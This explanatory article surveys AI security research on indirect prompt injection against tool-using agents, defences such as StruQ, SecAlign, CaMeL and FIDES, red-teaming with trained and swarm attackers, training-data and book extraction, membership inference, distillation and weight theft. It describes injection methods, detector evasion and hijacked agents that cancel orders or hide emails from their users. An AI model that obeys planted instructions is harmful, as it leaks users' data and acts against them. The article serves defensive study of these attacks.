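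## What changes when the model reads untrusted content and uses tools?

Refusal training and filters mostly guard against users who want something forbidden. They help much less against indirect prompt injection, where the attack is in content the model reads while working on an ordinary request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built around GPT-4.

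The attack works because the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved content reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and only training makes the model treat them as important. A sentence in the retrieved content can therefore have the same effect as one in the system prompt. Greshake and colleagues compare reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

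An attacker needs no access to the model or to the victim's account. They can email the injected text to the victim, leave it in a code repository, or put it on a web page and wait for a model to retrieve it. The text can be invisible to people or part of an image. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user wants a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't solve this problem, because the wording is the same in both cases.

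### How text becomes an action

To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and settings as text, and the surrounding software runs the call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the software adds the tool's result to the conversation and queries the model again until the model writes a final answer. An instruction planted in one result can therefore influence every later call. The calls run with the user's permissions, so an email server processes a message that steals data like any other message from the user.

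An injection that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run code or give away private data, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. They cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Greshake and colleagues had also warned that injections could spread like computer worms, because an email assistant both reads and sends messages.

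### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can try to teach a model which part of its input to obey. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to early payphones, which carried voices and control signals on the same line. Callers could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset, until phone companies separated the two channels.

StruQ imitates that separation. A program in front of the model puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate fields, divided by reserved tokens, and removes anything in the data that resembles those tokens. StruQ also fine-tunes the model on examples that include extra instructions in the data field, which the correct answer ignores. In tests, every hand-written attack then succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the quality of the model's responses fell little or not at all. An optimised attack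 on a Llama model still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. Both fields still pass through the same network, so StruQ, unlike the phone companies' repair, relies on learned behaviour.

Two of StruQ's developers also worked on SecAlign, which trains on pairs of replies to the same poisoned input $x$. The good reply $y^+$ does the user's task, and the bad reply $y^-$ follows the planted instruction. Training reduces the loss

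$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives a reply's probability under the current weights, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one.

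Adaptive attackers beat both methods. Nasr and colleagues showed this for StruQ and for SecAlign's successor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which optimised attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time against StruQ, and 46% or 88% of the time against SecAlign, depending on the benchmark. According to He and colleagues, the problem is that the training examples come from a handful of templates. A model can learn to ignore text that resembles the templates without learning to check whether an action serves the user. Their own defence trains the model to reason about this at every step, using a simulated attacker that earns extra reward for trying new strategies.

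*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a trained attacker on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained a language model to attack other models, using roughly as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as fixing code, and one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the result.

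The software then inserts the final version and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack obeys the rules and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task, so it can't maximize its reward by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning updates both models. In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red tended to end up using only one kind of attack, so the researchers trained it against several defenders.

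OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half, along with some kinds of task, for testing. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. It also resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, which had almost always succeeded against GPT-5.1.

The tests leave out safeguards around the model, which makes them harsher than real use. But GPT-Red helped train the model it was testing, and an attacker using different methods might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training with images and long conversations. Outside simulations, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

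### Detecting planted instructions

A separate detector can check each page or email before the main model reads it. However, an attacker can get past a detector trained on obvious commands by wording an instruction as part of an ordinary description, as He and colleagues found. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also split an instruction between documents that look harmless separately, or write it in an encoding that the main model understands but the detector doesn't.

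Good results on a standard test don't rule out these failures. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a detector called Attention Tracker perfectly separated injections from clean text on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of injections on another benchmark, and all of them after a simple adaptive attack.

Other detectors look for changes in behaviour. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls. This can fail if the injection is conditional. An instruction that applies only when the user asks to pay an invoice may have no effect when that request is hidden.

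### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some researchers assume injections will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what a successful injection can do. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A planner chooses the actions based on the user's request and is never given outside content. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools.

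CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds tags to every piece of data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the data came from and who may read it. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise recent messages about Project X and send the summary to their manager, an example from Costa and colleagues. An attacker has sent the user a message with an instruction to forward the newest email in the mailbox to a stranger. A CaMeL-style assistant would proceed as follows:

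1. The planner sees only the request and the available tools. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox for Project X, has the quarantined model summarise the results, looks up the manager in the user's contacts and sends the summary to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the search and tags each message with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the attacker's. If it follows the planted instruction, it can only write different text. The interpreter stores this text with the messages' tags and does not show it to the planner.
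4. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the tool call and its tags. The address came from the user's contacts, and the manager may read all the messages behind the summary, so the policy allows the call.

The stranger receives nothing, because the program has no forwarding step and the planted text can't add one. But the attacker could still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model write that Project X is on schedule when it isn't.

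The tags matter more if the user wants the summary sent to an address given in one of the messages. The program would then take the address from text that an attacker may have written, and splitting the work between two models wouldn't prevent the theft. The tag shows that the address came from outside, so the policy can block the call.

Costa and colleagues built a similar system at Microsoft, called FIDES. If a context contains $n$ items with trust labels $\ell_i$ and sets of permitted readers $R_i$, the labels for the whole context are

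$$\ell = \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n, \qquad R = R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ selects the least trusted label, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. Only people allowed to read every item may read something based on all of them. A policy can forbid certain actions in an untrusted context, such as sending email outside the company, even if the message looks harmless.

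A planner that read a single hostile web page would therefore no longer be allowed to take such actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context. FIDES hides only the data that would change the label. It can also let the quarantined model return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, but attacks succeeded without the policy checks.

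### What the separation costs

These designs suit tasks that the planner can map out in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do app, the planner can't know which tools it needs until it gets some information from the list. An attacker who can add an entry to the list would write the instruction there.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The loss of usefulness would probably be larger in work that depends mostly on the contents of outside documents. When both agents were subject to policy checks, which often block the basic agent, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks switched off for both, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks.

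The labels can also be wrong. Users sometimes paste text from a web page into their own request, and the system then trusts it. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Chang and colleagues warn that an instruction that reaches an agent's long-term memory may return in a later session as trusted guidance, so developers need separate controls on what an agent may store.

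CaMeL also has technical gaps. Its developers showed that hidden data can leak through side effects of how the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

An attack can also succeed through an action that the system permits. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a model that reads customers' emails and either approves a refund or passes the case to a person. Company policy allows automatic refunds of up to $5. A customer asks for $200 and adds an instruction to skip the checks. The model can't invent a new action, but the attacker only needs it to approve the refund, and it has to read the email to get the amount. Ordinary code could compare the amount with the limit here, but many decisions can't be made by comparing numbers.

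TrustJev scores each option using the policy alone, then limits how much the email can change that score. In a test by Xu and colleagues, it made the right decision under all 32 attacks in 96% of cases, compared with 81% for the next-best model. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

Few researchers have run adaptive attacks on system-level designs. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so adapting the attack didn't help. But they used only one attack template and Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and they say the result doesn't settle the question. A language model writes Progent's rules, which gives a better attacker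 an obvious target.

### A public competition on agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one, the attack had to make an assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that a user who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything.

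Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate produced many successes because each model faced thousands of attempts. In the main rounds, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not clearly more robust.

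Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. But each attack had only one turn to work. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, and all now have successors.

Attacks that worked on the strongest model often worked on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, and they succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Near-identical versions of one attack, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models share a weakness that comes from how developers train them to follow instructions, and call for defences in the design of the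 whole system.

### Cooperating AI agents as attackers

Fewer than 1% of the contest's attacks succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker to test whether developers had solved prompt injection.

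The attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent writes injections and tests them on the defending model up to 20 times, so the defending model faces up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents share notes and can see the best attempts so far. They also get partial credit for triggering the right tool with the wrong settings, which helps them improve on near misses. The table shows how often each model resisted in 100 scenarios when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the study.

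| Defending model | Resisted within 150 queries | Resisted at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, they failed to compromise Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries.

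These figures do not show how often real attacks would succeed, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement while the agent was booking a tutoring session. This tested whether a model obeys the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. A model might still refuse to send out passwords after an injection has distracted it from its task. Kurakin and colleagues reply that routine steps can be harmful in combination, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

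Attack success seems to depend heavily on the test conditions. Attackers running on GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of the main scenarios within 150 queries. In a smaller experiment on AgentDojo's tasks, with the external defences on, similar attackers beat it in 6 of 80 scenarios. They had only 25 queries there, so the defences and the more harmful goals may explain only part of the difference.

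### Injection through what an agent sees

Some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested them with pop-ups that imitate login requests, human-verification checks and offers of browser extensions. The harmful part is the button's destination, which isn't visible in the screenshot. The attack is closer to phishing than to a hidden command, because the visible text looks like something a user might reasonably have to deal with.

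They tested two agents, both running on a small open-weight model. One saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. With no defence, the agents completed the attacker's goal in 92% and 89% of runs. Pop-ups adapted to each defence succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both agents. Adaptation explains little of that average, since most defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. It mattered more for SnapGuard, a detector that held the fixed pop-ups to 24% and 16% but let the adapted ones succeed about 80% of the time.

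Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and to 77% for the other agent. This result also doesn't show what would happen if the attacker adapted again.

Stronger models resist visual attacks better, but some attacks still succeed. In the public competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots, compared with 0.6% when it called tools through text. Web browsing is also hard to fit into a CaMeL-style design, because an agent usually has to see a page before it can choose the next click.

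### Hardening the model or limiting what it may do

Training has made models much harder to hijack while still letting them act on what they read, but how well it protects them depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. That last rate is far too high for an agent that can move money. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

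If the labels and policies are right, limits on an agent's actions don't weaken when the attacker gets a better model or more attempts, so they are the better main defence for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Asking the user to confirm every such action is a weaker limit because, as Costa and colleagues note, people tire of confirmation requests and attackers can deceive them.

Hardening is still necessary where limits don't help, such as against false summaries and bad choices between permitted actions. How much of each an agent needs depends on what it can do. An occasional injection is tolerable in an assistant that only drafts emails for its user to check. An assistant that reads the inbox and pays invoices needs a rule that an email can never supply a new payee's account number, even if that means the user sometimes has to type it in.

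## What can outsiders extract from a deployed model?

Limiting an agent's actions doesn't protect everything an outsider might want. Even a chatbot without tools gives access to several things worth taking.

| Target | Where it is | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Material in the current context | In the text the model is processing | A conversation with the model, or an injected instruction |
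| Training data | Spread through the weights | Queries, and often the beginning of the text |
| The model's abilities | In the weights, but visible in the answers | Many answers, and computers to train another model |
| The weights | On the operator's computers | A break-in or a helpful insider |

### Hidden instructions and documents

The current context, which normally includes the operator's system prompt, is usually the easiest of these to extract because the model has the text word for word. Developers can train a model not to reveal its system prompt, and operators can block replies that copy it, but a filter for exact copies misses a translation or a summary. Models sometimes invent a system prompt when a user asks for one, so a single reply is weak evidence. If the same text appears in several separate conversations, it is probably real.

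Operators should therefore assume that users will read the system prompt, and keep passwords out of it. Software can protect retrieved documents more strongly by checking the user's permissions before fetching each one, so that the context never contains anything this user shouldn't see.

### What a model memorises

A model has memorised a text if its weights encode that text. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if there is a $k$-token string $p$ such that

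$$p \,\|\, s \in D \quad \text{and} \quad f(p) = s$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $\|$ joins two texts, and $f(p)$ is the model's continuation of $p$ when the software always picks the most probable token.

"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with up to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its own training data. A passage counted as extractable if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly, given the text before them. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared only a few times in the data were rarely extractable, but the share grew with the logarithm of the number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

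These shares are high partly because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. To test whether the models could have completed the passages by guessing, the researchers gave the same ones to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

A model is more likely to reproduce a repeated passage because every copy moves the weights towards the same continuation. Removing duplicates from the training data helps, but models still reproduced some passages that had only a few copies. Deleting duplicate files may also leave in thousands of web pages that quote the same famous book.

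### From GPT-2 to whole books

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected passages that GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second model did. Over 600 of 1,800 candidates were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address and phone number.

Training a model to act as a chatbot makes it less likely to continue a passage from a book or web page, but the memorised text stays in the weights. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an attack that made ChatGPT abandon its chatbot style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate.

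Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted long passages of books from four commercial models. They supplied a sentence or so from the beginning of each book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from tests in August and September 2025:

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
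|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The shares count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and extracted nothing. The table isn't a ranking, because they used different settings for each model. They chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments with books in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four models now have successors, which may have memorised different amounts or have better filters.

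A model doesn't memorise everything it trains on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, can write out almost all of one Harry Potter book from a short opening. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the same procedure failed on the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote plausible text of its own instead.

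### When does a match show memorisation?

The most dramatic figures are disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure is invalid. The method counted any run of five matching words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. It also pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, and each prompt contained a detailed summary that could give away the wording.

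Cooper also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, so isn't neutral, but the criticism seems right. A competent writer with a detailed summary and 100 attempts would probably also produce many of the same five-word phrases. Cooper accepts that the longest passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a general test. They score how readily the model generates a passage $s$, and do the same for $N$ similar passages $W_i$ that were not in its training data. The p-value is

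$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high as the tested passage's score $s$, the p-value is 0.001, and memorisation is a much better explanation than luck. In a test on Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly completed 10-token endings 7.5% of the time for training passages and 1.8% of the time for comparison passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was therefore due to predictable text.

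The same method can detect memorised passages that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, a 50-token passage with a probability as low as $10^{-27}$ was still far more likely than it would have been if Llama hadn't memorised it.

Ordinary use reveals much less training data than a deliberate attack. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training data. At most 0.03% of outputs were exact copies of 50 tokens or more when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 0.14–0.52% when it was the beginning of a training document (the attack). With no prompt, the models often copied as much as under attack, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates.

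### Pictures and music

Image generators also memorise training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so they looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same one. They found 109 copies of training images, most of which showed a recognisable person.

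"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" recovered about one memorised image per 3,200 captions from Stable Diffusion, even though it used the captions most likely to work. Google's Imagen produced 23 memorised images from 1,000 captions. It also reproduced three unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data, so an image can be memorised without being repeated.

Removing duplicate images from the training data doesn't fully prevent extraction. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that models trained on deduplicated images could still reproduce templates, which are images that are identical except for one part. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered some of these from an early version of Stable Diffusion without captions. They repeatedly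 added noise to an image and had the model remove it, until the result stopped changing. One result was a furnished room that online shops use to display different artworks, so each shop's image is a different file showing the same room. This attack requires control over the steps of image generation, which a downloaded model allows but a hosted service normally doesn't.

There is less evidence about music. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few developers of music generators measure memorisation. Independent researchers have bypassed lyric filters, including those of commercial services, by using words that sound like the original lyrics but are spelt differently. The filters miss these words, but the model still associates their sound with the memorised song.

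### Was this item in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in the training data, without necessarily recovering it. The answer alone can be sensitive, for instance if all the training data came from patients with one disease. Authors may also want to know whether a company trained a model on their books.

The simplest attack guesses that an item $x$ was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. But a nursery rhyme or a plain blue sky has a low loss anyway. A stronger attack trains many reference models, some with $x$ and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles:

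$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell(x;\theta) \mid x \in D)}{p(\ell(x;\theta) \mid x \notin D)}$$

Here $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the target model's loss on $x$, and a high ratio suggests that $x$ was in the training data $D$. In experiments with small image generators, Nasr and colleagues used this attack to identify over 70% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. The attack identified more training images for generators that produced better pictures.

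Researchers usually cannot afford to train even one reference model on the scale of a large language model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes a large effort to train reference models at that scale. The strong membership inference attacks worked on pretrained language models, but their overall success was limited.

Web data also makes it hard to test weaker attacks fairly. Suppose a tester uses Wikipedia articles from before the model's training as members and later articles as non-members. A program that looks for mentions of recent events would separate the two groups without querying the model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of 15 attacks on OLMo 2 models, therefore matches the two groups on quality, period and vocabulary. It also has a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can see how much the mismatch affects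 an attack's score.

Even with matching, an article that a developer left out of the training data may still appear there as a quotation or a near copy, so it is unclear whether the article should count as part of the training data. A membership score is therefore weak evidence in a dispute over a particular book. A long exact extract is much stronger evidence, because the model can't have memorised a passage that wasn't in its training data. Failing to extract a book doesn't show whether the model was trained on it, as *Sandman Slim* illustrates.

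### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, training is about as likely to produce any given model with the example as without it, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that an example was in the data can become at most 73% sure if $\varepsilon = 1$. If $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

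The guarantee covers every attack, even by someone who has the weights. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a membership inference attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most about 2.7% of members, compared with over 70% for the unprotected image generators.

The usual method limits how much each example can influence a training step and then adds noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

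Here $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$, $B$ is the number of examples in the step, $C$ is the largest influence one example can have, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2022 that training this way takes more computation, progresses more slowly and generally produces a worse model. Rare facts are affected most, because the noise can hide information that appears in only one or two examples.

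Differential privacy's guarantee covers one example at a time. If a text appears ten times, the effective $\varepsilon$ is up to ten times as large, so repeated texts, which models memorise most readily, get the least protection. The same applies to a person whose details appear in many documents, unless the developer treats all those documents as one example. Differential privacy therefore suits a hospital that fine-tunes a model on one record per patient much better than a company that pretrains on the web.

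### Copying a model's abilities

A rival may want a model's skills more than its data. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher):

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q,\; y \sim p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p_{\phi}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions the developer sends, and $\phi$ are the student's weights. Training works as it does in pretraining, except that the text comes from the teacher. The student mostly learns what the questions cover. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because they show the intermediate steps. The operator's filters don't carry over to the student, whose developer decides whether it learns to refuse anything.

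Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In a joint advisory on distillation that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They also allege that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development. For example, the agencies say Moonshot's Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5.

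China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

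Some of the American claims also go beyond the public evidence. The agencies say that to train R1 and V3, DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither of these American models came out before August 2025. Updated versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Large-scale copying probably took place, but it is unclear how much it contributed to the Chinese models.

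### Can an operator prevent copying?

A **rate limit** caps how much one account can use the model. In the campaigns Anthropic described, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A cap low enough to stop the copying would also stop many ordinary customers.

**Detection** therefore requires linking accounts that work together. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. The agencies also want companies to share their findings, because the accused companies allegedly spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers.

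The agencies also advise companies to subtly **alter the outputs** they give suspected copiers, so that the answers make worse training material. But the agencies report that copiers check answer quality to spot such countermeasures. Honest customers whom the operator wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing it, whereas if their accounts were blocked, they would at least have a decision to appeal against.

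None of this helps much if the copier never contacts the operator. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop than direct copying. Those conversations may come from real customers using their accounts normally, so the accounts would not look suspicious.

### Stolen weights

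Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the operator's filters, rate limits or monitoring, and the operator can't ban the thief or update the stolen copy. Refusal training comes with the weights, but the thief can remove it by fine-tuning. The only protections left are those that limit what the model learned, such as filtering the pretraining data or training with differential privacy.

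In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
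| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the report covers 38 ways to steal weights. The report's security levels are recommendations, and a company that claims to have reached one may not have done so. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements for data centres.

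Large model weights are slow to steal if the operator limits the data centre's outgoing traffic. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months, which gives the operator time to notice. A small text service could run within such a limit because its answers are short, but a video generator would need far more outgoing traffic, and a thief could hide the copying in it.

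Protecting a model's weights doesn't by itself protect the knowledge of how to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to training methods and design know-how, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Someone could reveal some of these insights in a brief conversation, so limiting outgoing traffic wouldn't protect them.

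## Can generated content be identified after it is released?

An operator has no control over generated content once a user copies it elsewhere. Anyone who wants to know where the content came from can look for three kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the operator's software puts into the words, pixels or sound. The second is a signed note in the file that records the content's origin. The third is resemblance to a model's output, which is all a detector can judge if the content has neither of the first two.

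### A watermark made of word choices

At many points in a text, several next words would do equally well, and the software picks one at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) used this freedom to hide a pattern in the text. Before each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured words. The split changes each time, so no word is favoured throughout. Anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count how many favoured words a text contains.

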